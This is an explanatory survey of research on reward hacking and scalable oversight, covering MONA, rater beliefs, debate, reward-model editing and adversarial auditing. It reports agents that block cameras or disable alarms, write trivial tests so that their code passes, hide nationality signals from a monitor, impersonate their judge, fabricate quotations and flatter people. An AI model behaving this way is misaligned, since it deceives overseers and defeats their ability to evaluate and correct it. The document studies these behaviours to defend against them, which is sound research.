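The overseer could examine how the agent produced the picture, but this requires some understanding of how the agent works inside. They could also reject everything they don't understand. This would make the agent less useful, because many actions work well for reasons that are hard to discover.

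Suppose the overseer instead accepts actions that have worked before. An agent that protects a computer network might try a hundred changes to its settings, one of which happens to disable the alarm. No attacks would be recorded after that change, so the overseer would learn to approve similar changes. The agent never trained on outcomes, but its overseer learned from them, so the ratings would reward disabling the alarm.

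Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, pose a later form of the problem. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning system chooses actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering that the pictures don't show, and the task is to get the model to report it. Other researchers try to draw out such facts through debate, in which a second model is rewarded for pointing out what the first omitted.

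### What raters expect the agent to do next

A foresight rating also depends on how well the overseer expects the agent to act afterward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. An overseer who wrongly assumes that the car drives perfectly will approve of the short road, and the trained car may go over the cliff.

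The researchers represent this belief as an imagined policy. In their model, a rater's preference depends on each action's advantage under that policy, which is how much better the action is than what the imagined agent would do on average. Suppose a risky action leads to a situation where the agent either wins or loses a point, while a safe action earns nothing. The rater should prefer the risky action only if the agent will win more than half the time.

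Dandekar and colleagues also limit how much damage a mistaken belief can do. Suppose the rater's estimate of an action's long-term value differs by δ from the estimate under ideal beliefs, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The trained policy's expected total reward then falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

An error of 0.5 could therefore cause a loss of up to 5 points when γ is 0.9. The result assumes that raters make no random mistakes, that each comparison covers a single step, and that the policy follows every stated preference.

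They tested the idea in a small grid with cliffs, using simulated raters. An agent that moved at random half the time scored an average of −8.45 with raters who assumed it never did, and −7.36 with raters who knew how often it did. Underestimating the agent's reliability also lowered its score. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 with raters who knew this, and 3.47 with raters who expected random moves half the time. Accurate beliefs weren't always best, since an agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 3.11 with raters who assumed it never did, and 1.47 with raters who knew the true rate.

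To find out whether real raters think this way, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of one drifting between lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the car crash chose the more cautious clip more often than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015).

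The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Still, both groups judged the same kinds of clips, so the difference between them suggests that their opinion of the car influenced their ratings.

This adds a difficulty for decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues' simulated overseer rated each action as if the agent would act well afterwards. They note that it should ideally have rated actions by what the current policy would do next, so the ratings would have to change as the policy learned. Human overseers would also need to keep revising their forecast of how the agent will act. The MONA method relies on the same kind of forecast.

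Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters recent, representative examples of the agent's behaviour. A developer could bias the ratings by showing only successes. Even representative examples could mislead raters if the agent drives more carefully during demonstrations than in ordinary use.

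## Combining short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic training removes an agent's reason to set up later rewards, but it also removes the usual way of teaching an agent to plan. An agent that learns only from immediate reward has no reason to gather data or prepare a workspace, because the benefits of those steps come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to restore planning, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method credits each action only with its own reward, but that reward includes foresight approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

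### Hacks that take more than one step

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient by themselves. For example, an agent might cover a camera and then do something the camera was meant to catch. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action, such as a flattering answer, earns a high reward on its own. A step ends whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to.

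Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can lead to situations no overseer has seen. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but the researchers wanted a method that would work even when nobody notices the hacking.

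### What MONA trains an agent to maximise

At step *i*, let r(i) be the immediate reward and A(i) the foresight approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with r(i) plus all later rewards, discounted by γ, and purely myopic training credits it with r(i) alone. MONA maximises

r(i) + A(i)

Suppose the robotic hand earns 1 point for each step that looks like a grasp on camera. If it moves to the object and then closes its fingers, it earns 0 and then 1. If it first moves in front of the camera, it earns 0 and then 1 point for each of the next two steps, because whatever it does there looks like a grasp. With no discounting, ordinary training credits approaching the object with 1 point and moving in front of the camera with 2, so the hand learns to block the camera. Purely myopic training credits both opening moves with 0, so the hand doesn't learn to prefer either. Under MONA,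 an overseer who reads the proposed moves might give 0.8 for approaching the object and 0.1 for moving towards the camera, so the hand learns to approach the object.

It is enough that the overseer sees no use in moving towards the camera, even if they don't recognise the trick. An agent gets no extra approval for a clever plan that its overseer can't follow.

Developers can use MONA with standard learning algorithms. They let the agent complete a task, split the record into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and update the policy as usual. The approval can come from a formula, a reward model or a person's judgement. It can also come from a long research project, since the agent doesn't have to wait for approval while it works.

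However, the approval must not depend on what the action actually led to, which rules out step ratings computed from later success. *AttnSR* (2026) describes one way to compute such ratings. The method uses a model's internal attention to estimate which earlier steps mattered to its final response, then rewards or penalises those steps according to how the task ended. This raised an agent's success rate on one benchmark from 91.2% to 97.1%.

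### What the agent still has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove which control incentives MONA removes. When an ordinary agent chooses its action at step *i*, it has a control incentive on s(i), the state that the action immediately produces, on every later state in the task, and on every reward from r(i) onwards. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on s(i), r(i) and A(i).

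The proof traces the causal paths from an action to the rewards that count towards its credit. In ordinary training, the action affects s(i), which affects s(i+1) and so on, and each of these states leads to a reward that counts. Under MONA the later states and rewards still exist, but the later rewards no longer count towards this action, so its effects on later states cannot add to its credit.

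The approval A(i) is still on the list, so the agent can gain by making the overseer think too highly of its current action. It might describe the action persuasively, choose an action with a flaw that the overseer can't see, or edit the rating if one action is enough. MONA therefore closes the appearance and influence paths only where they run through later steps. Letting the agent explain its actions may help the overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make single-step hacking more likely.

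Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it never appears. The first half of a hack might look like a good idea by itself. The overseer will then approve it, and the agent may find the second half one step away. The researchers think stumbling on a hack this way is much less dangerous than searching for one, but they could not prove that MONA prevents it. A model may also have acquired goals from other parts of its training and pursue them over many steps.

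MONA lets an agent do more than copy its overseer. If A(i) equals the future reward that an expert would collect after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. If the approval reflects an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy. But in these theorems, success means collecting the given reward. When that reward is faulty, an optimal policy includes the hacks, so an overseer who forecast the reward perfectly would approve the steps leading up to them. For safety, the approval has to reflect what the overseer wants, not just what will score well.

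### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on two tasks of two steps each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods used the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the agent read a problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program to solve it. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how well the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for long code. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

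After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of good tests. This result held across ten training runs per method.

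The ratings show why. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose, ignoring the length penalty, that the program passes six of ten thorough tests but all ten trivial ones. Ordinary training then credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while MONA credits both with 0.1. MONA therefore gave the agent no incentive to prefer either kind, so the variety in its tests presumably came from the model's existing habits. A rating that also covered thoroughness would have been a more demanding test of foresight approval.

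In the loan task, the agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. By design, the correct label agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

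The ordinary agent scored well above that. Its summaries carried a hidden signal of nationality that the monitor missed, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the stated nationality on each application sharply reduced the agent's performance, which shows that nationality affected its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

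The researchers tested whether the trick took two steps by giving the ordinary agent's summaries to a copy of the original model, which then made the decisions. Early in training, the agent had only a small advantage over this copy, so most of the trick was in the summaries. The advantage later grew because the agent learned to read its own signal better than the original model could.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality but still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely tried doing so openly. Training on outcomes can therefore produce a hidden signal even when openness would earn more reward.

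Farquhar and colleagues designed both tasks to make multi-step hacking likely, so the results don't show how often it happens elsewhere. In another task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, and they ended up bidding much as they did under MONA.

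### Blocking the camera

A two-step task is too short to show how far ahead an agent can safely look, so Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole.

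The researchers calculated the foresight approval from a policy that does the task as intended. With this approval, a fully myopic agent pushed in one box and stopped. They then let agents count rewards over more and more future steps, which gave a range of methods between MONA and ordinary training. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

Adding random errors to the approval made the fully myopic agent less reliable. Agents then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. In this experiment, short-sighted training prevented hacking, and approval made the agent competent.

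MONA could also undo a hack that an agent had already learned. When the researchers applied it to a policy that always blocked the camera, the policy learned to do the task properly in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This suggests that MONA doesn't work merely by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

### Six ways to construct the approval

Developers may want to replace the overseer's forecast with something more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, made the loan decision. The researchers then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

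Reward hacking returned even though the agent was still fully myopic and couldn't coordinate with later decisions, which the frozen model made. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to consider nationality without being told to. If the frozen model is right 70% of the time with a neutral summary and 90% of the time with one that leads it to consider nationality, approval is 0.4 for the neutral summary and 0.8 for the other. A human overseer reading both might see no difference between them.

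The table lists six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next | The overseer may misjudge the action |
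| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer them into completing a hack without realising it |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
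| Has the agent finish the task in reality and adds up the later rewards | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting the action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they built the ratings for their two main language-model experiments this way. This approach allows more than the safest method because people can often judge plans they couldn't have devised or carried out.

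With a prediction market, a better forecast can make training less safe. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal, realise that the agent would score well, and bid up the price. An overseer who saw only the price would approve the summary and reward the hack without knowing it existed. The frozen-model experiment is close to the fourth row of the table, except that the frozen model replaces the overseer.

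### Approval from a learned model

In practice, developers would probably have to train a model to predict the overseer's approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) made a first attempt at this in the same grid world by training two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's actions. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

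| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm what that data contains but are not a new replication. The last row is Heath's own result, in which the agent didn't hack but failed at the task most of the time.

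That failure makes the 0% hard to interpret. Heath trained agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The figure for ordinary training comes from the original, longer runs. If an ordinary agent also didn't hack after such brief training, the 0% would be weak evidence about MONA.

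One of the classifiers had also learned to recognise the hack, which real overseers may not be able to do, and MONA is most useful when nobody can. But the classifiers were very simple, and a better model with more training might recover much of the lost performance. Heath's experiment can't show whether that recovery would also bring back the hacking.

### Lost discoveries

In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it, because an overseer would have rated it poorly at the time.

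In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward might be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be a discovery or a hack, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people will always be able to tell which. MONA gives up both the discoveries and the hacks. It can still produce superhuman agents, but they will nearly always earn less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way. A developer who judges a system by measured reward will therefore see the lower reward but not the hacks that MONA prevented.

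For this reason the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor agents more closely, but warned against training agents on the monitor's verdicts. They compared such training to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the misbehaviour the monitor can't detect survives. A developer who cannot accept even a few hidden failures might need MONA sooner.

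Long hacks have since become less hypothetical. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on very long software projects and found that several attempts to cheat the grading took 30 to 40 steps or more, although no attempt earned any reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task. *SpecBench* (2026) found that reward hacking by coding agents got worse as the programs they had to write got longer, and that more capable models did it less but still did it. Both papers tested agents that had already been trained, so neither shows how much of this behaviour came from training on long-term rewards or how much MONA would have prevented.

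### Choosing the size of a step

MONA protects only against hacks that span several steps, so its safety depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a single click, an agent can do little harm before the overseer next rates it, but if a step is a week of work, the agent can complete a whole hack within it. The overseer then faces the same problem as with ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step safely shorter than the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm, and short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Steps could be quite long for a weak agent, but nobody knows how short they would have to be for a strongly superhuman one.

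Developers can also keep the steps small and let the agent count rewards over the next few steps. In the grid world, a longer horizon was safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, because the hack then took more moves. Developers usually won't know how long the shortest hack is, so they have to guess cautiously. Looking further ahead doesn't reliably improve performance either. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the second agent pursues a moderate reward that leads to a large loss.

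### How MONA differs from RLHF

RLHF for chatbots is already close to MONA. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, and training doesn't credit a reply with the ratings of later ones. By the reasoning behind MONA, this makes it safer than training a chatbot on the result of a whole conversation.

The difference is larger for agents. In Lang and colleagues' software installer example, the rating of the finished log rewards every command that helped produce it, including the one that suppresses error messages. Under MONA, the overseer would rate that command when the agent proposed it and could ask what use it was.

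Unlike in standard RLHF, raters in MONA judge how much an action will help later. MONA can also combine their ratings with an immediate reward from the environment, such as the share of tests that a program passes, which standard RLHF doesn't use.

### Ngo's objections

Farquhar and colleagues cite objections to myopic training that the researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. One is that the overseer has to know the value of every action in advance. In ordinary training, the overseer only needs to recognise a good result, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. If an agent sends an email, for example, an ordinary overseer can wait for the reply, but a myopic one has to rate the email immediately. Ngo argued that training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades, because someone would first have had to understand the advantages of each move.

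Ngo also argued that myopic training is not inherently different from ordinary training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action *a* in state *s*. An ordinary agent will learn the same behaviour if its reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′* is

M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

When this agent adds up its future rewards, the subtracted term cancels the value of what comes next, leaving only M(s, a). Every approval scheme therefore has an ordinary counterpart that adds up future rewards. So if an agent must think about the long term to get a good approval score, myopic training will favour agents that do.

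Defenders of myopic training largely accept this last point. But by the formula, the equivalent reward would be unusual. If an action leads to a state in which the overseer gives inflated ratings, the subtracted term cancels the gain. Ordinary rewards have no such correction, and a developer would need the approval ratings to compute it. Ngo also noted that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with the feedback.

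Ngo's most serious objection concerns manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that will win over its overseer. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough, it will contain the propaganda, which may sway the overseer into rating the opening more highly. Ngo doubted that a less detailed prediction could guide an agent through a hard task such as building a rocket, where the overseer must know months ahead which bolts will be needed.

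The experiment with the frozen model supports part of this argument, since an accurate preview of the result brought the hacking back. The other experiments show that crude approval can train a useful agent, but only on tasks much easier than building a rocket. Defenders reply that the overseer can be more capable than the agent, as when a slow team of people and AI systems trains a fast agent. They also expect errors in approval to do less damage than errors in a long-term reward, because the overseer would have to approve every step towards a disaster. Nobody has yet tested MONA on a task hard enough to settle the question.

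Ngo preferred to add some myopic supervision to a mostly ordinary training process. The grid-world agents with intermediate horizons are a small example of this mixture, and some of them did the task well without hacking.

### Foresight or hindsight

MONA's rule against using results conflicts with hindsight feedback, which made Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot much more useful to its customers. Farquhar and colleagues describe hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, which is a single-step hack. They object that once ratings depend on results, an agent can gain by arranging the results the overseer will see, possibly over several steps. For future superhuman systems, they think it will be safer to use foresight and to tackle single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight.

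Much depends on what the overseer can find out beforehand. A customer who relies on the chatbot for facts can't tell a false promise from a true one, so foresight approval from that customer would reward lying. An overseer with the table of product features could reject the lie before the purchase. In the loan task, by contrast, the monitor read every summary and still missed the hidden signal, but the agent didn't learn to send the signal unless its summaries earned credit for the decisions that followed.

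## Making the overseer's judgement harder to fool

MONA doesn't stop an agent from fooling the overseer with a single answer. Developers who want to keep training on approval can try to help the overseer judge answers, or to correct the reward model that learns from the overseer's ratings. Both approaches mainly make it harder for an agent to win approval with answers that only look good.

### Critique and debate

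In the drug-trial example, an overseer who sees only tidy statistics will probably approve a report that leaves out the worst patients. With model-written critique, a second model compares the report with the trial data and flags that 400 people enrolled but only 370 appear in the results. The overseer can check this claim even if they can't judge the rest of the report.

Debate turns critique into a contest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. One version works like this:

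1. A proposer answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A critic reads the answer and argues that it is wrong.
3. In longer debates, the proposer replies to the criticism.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. The proposer earns reward if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns reward if the judge rejects it.

In another version, two debaters defend different answers and the judge picks one.

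A wrong answer should be risky for the proposer, because the critic gains by exposing it. But this works only if the critic can find the mistake and the judge can recognise it once shown, so much of the informed oversight problem remains unsolved. The proposer can also still win approval by influencing the judge, and the critic now has an incentive to do the same.

Experiments in 2022 and 2024 found that model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also cites evidence that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to criticise. It isn't clear which effect will be larger as models improve.

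### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Many early debate experiments used QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the set-up. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hadn't, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where the overseer hears only from the model being trained to win approval.

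The first results on debate were discouraging. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), debates of one or two turns in 2022 didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with language models, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate when the adviser was more persuasive, because they deferred to it more whether or not it was right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then showed that training models to win debates could also make judges more accurate.

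These experiments made debate look better than it might elsewhere, because a debater could help a judge just by quoting the right passage. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. A judge who overlooks a subtle error in a proof already has all the evidence, so they need a different kind of help.

### How much do judges improve?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges on scientific and technological developments that few of them were likely to know about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser.

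| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

About half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic, so debate corrected many mistakes, but more than four in ten individual judges still ended up with the wrong answer. People who had read a debate also did better on a related question, but that improvement could easily have been chance. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could also easily have been chance, though the other AI judges mostly gained little.

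*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, supports the same conclusion. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Simpler kinds of help have been less effective. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always right, a realistic belief for an overseer. Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect.

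Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and let the critic agree with the proposer if it thought the answer was right. In three of five pairings, judges labelled answers more accurately with a critic than with an adviser who faced no critic, by 7 to 16 points. The accuracy score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

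In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold before training.

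With critics, judges in the three successful pairings also accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful error because it teaches the policy to repeat it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further replies added nothing measurable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later update, added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability to benefit.

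### Helpers can persuade as well as inform

An overseer who can't tell good work from bad may also be unable to judge whether the help they get is any good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult questions with an AI assistant that was secretly arguing for an assigned answer. Some assistants were always right and others were always wrong.

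When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. An overseer who rates work without finding out how it turned out is in a similar position to the people who got no feedback.

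Debate is meant to prevent this by giving the adviser an opponent, and Carro and colleagues' results suggest that the opponent matters. But debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, and Jones and colleagues found such an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their answer. Their study doesn't refute debate, because its advisers faced no opponent who could expose a false claim. But it gives little reason to assume that honest debaters will win without such an opponent.

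### Training against an assisted judge

A judge that is accurate before training may not stay accurate once a policy learns what persuades it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model to satisfy a weaker Gemini model acting as judge. In one version, the judge read only the answer. In the other, the same policy learned both to propose answers and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes accepted it, the proposer earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

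Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate while the policy's reward rose. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the policy didn't develop these tricks.

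The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between a judge working alone and a perfect check. The larger benefit was that accuracy with a critic didn't fall with further training, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop at the peak.

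The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the question. Letting the proposer reply kept the judge more accurate, even though the replies included emphatic passages in capital letters.

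Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually produce a critic that hacks the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a concurrent experiment they describe, also in mathematics, the proposer grew more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Debate can improve answers without producing an honest critic, which matters if people rely on the critic's objections.

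Training the policy in both roles seems to have been important. In preliminary tests, a critic kept fixed during training did no better than no critic, presumably because the proposer could learn what the critic missed. There is now good evidence for training against an assisted judge in mathematics, where a mistake is usually clear once someone points it out, but nobody has shown the same for essays, advice or research plans.

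### Ignoring what doesn't cause quality

Developers can also try to make the reward model ignore features that impress raters without improving the work. In the report-writing example, approval was *w* + 2*p*, where *w* is hours of work and *p* is hours of presentation. The developer wanted a reward that depended only on *w*.

A counterfactual pair isolates the unwanted part. It contains two answers that differ in only one feature, such as a report with three hours of work and three of presentation, and the same report with only one hour of presentation. Raters would give the first 9 points and the second 5. Since the work is identical, presentation alone explains the difference. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to presentation if it scores both versions equally:

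r(x, y with presentation p) = r(x, y with presentation p′)

where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. The 2025 paper *Beyond Reward Hacking: Causal Rewards for Large Language Model Alignment* applies this idea to RLHF. One simple way to encourage invariance is to add a penalty when fitting the reward model:

error in predicting ratings + λ × average (difference between the two scores in a pair)²

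If λ is large, the model can predict ratings from the work itself but gains little by using how the work is presented. This blocks only the path that developers specify, as a path-specific objective does.

Good pairs are hard to make, because someone has to change one feature and leave everything else alone. Without them, developers can set a weaker requirement, such as that long and short answers get similar scores on average. But if the long answers in the data really are better, a reward model that has to score both groups equally must ignore some of what makes them better.

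### Editing a reward model

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 1,203 matched pairs of sound and hacked answers to test and correct reward models. For 784 of these, lawyers wrote or revised sound answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The other pairs came from an existing set of general questions.

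Eight public reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Some did much worse on particular flaws. When the hacked version differed only in missing its caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher just 21% of the time.

A reward model of this type represents an answer as a list of numbers, *h*, and computes the score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. To edit the weights, *w*, the researchers took pairs that had fooled the model and averaged the change in *h* from the sound answer to the hacked one. They did this for the three or four kinds of flaw that each model handled worst, and then reduced the part of the weights that pointed in these directions:

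new w = w − α × (part of w along the hacking directions)

Suppose *h* contains only the hours of work and of presentation, with weights of 1 and 2. If the hacked answers replace an hour of work with an hour of presentation, setting α to 1 changes both weights to 1.5, so the model scores the sound and hacked answers equally. Setting α to 2 changes the weights to 2 and 1, so the model scores the sound answers higher. Liu and colleagues chose an α above 1 for every model, so the edited models slightly penalised the hacking directions rather than ignoring them.

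The edit raised the share of correct choices on the targeted flaws by an average of 21 percentage points, while the better of two retraining methods raised it by about 7. On other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse. Scores on a separate benchmark rose for seven of the eight models, but the researchers had also considered that benchmark when choosing α.

Removing only a general direction for style and length didn't help with the targeted flaws, so the models had learned something more specific than a preference for polished writing. The edit takes little compute and needs only a small fraction of the pairs. But Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against an edited model, so their results show only that it resists known tricks. It might still fail when a policy searches for new ones.

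### Training an attacker first

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, an Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it, so it has to keep finding new exploits.

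The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it while training the real policy:

reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ at 1, a suspicious answer that scores 8 but has a 20% chance of being genuine earns 1.6. An honest answer that scores 5 and has a 90% chance of being genuine earns 4.5. The formula works as intended only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small probability would raise a suspicious answer's score.

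The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Gaming means writing code that exploits the visible tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
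| Reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy that RLHF had added and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Gaming fell by two-thirds but remained almost five times as common as before RLHF. Beigi and colleagues also found that an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped against other kinds.

The method assumes that the Hacker finds any exploit the policy will later find. It also needs a way to tell which of the Hacker's answers are exploits. The researchers looked for answers that scored higher than the one raters preferred and whose internal representation differed from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. If an exploit works because raters like it, as with mild flattery, the difference may lie in the usual direction and the filter may miss it.

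### Penalising suspected reward hacking

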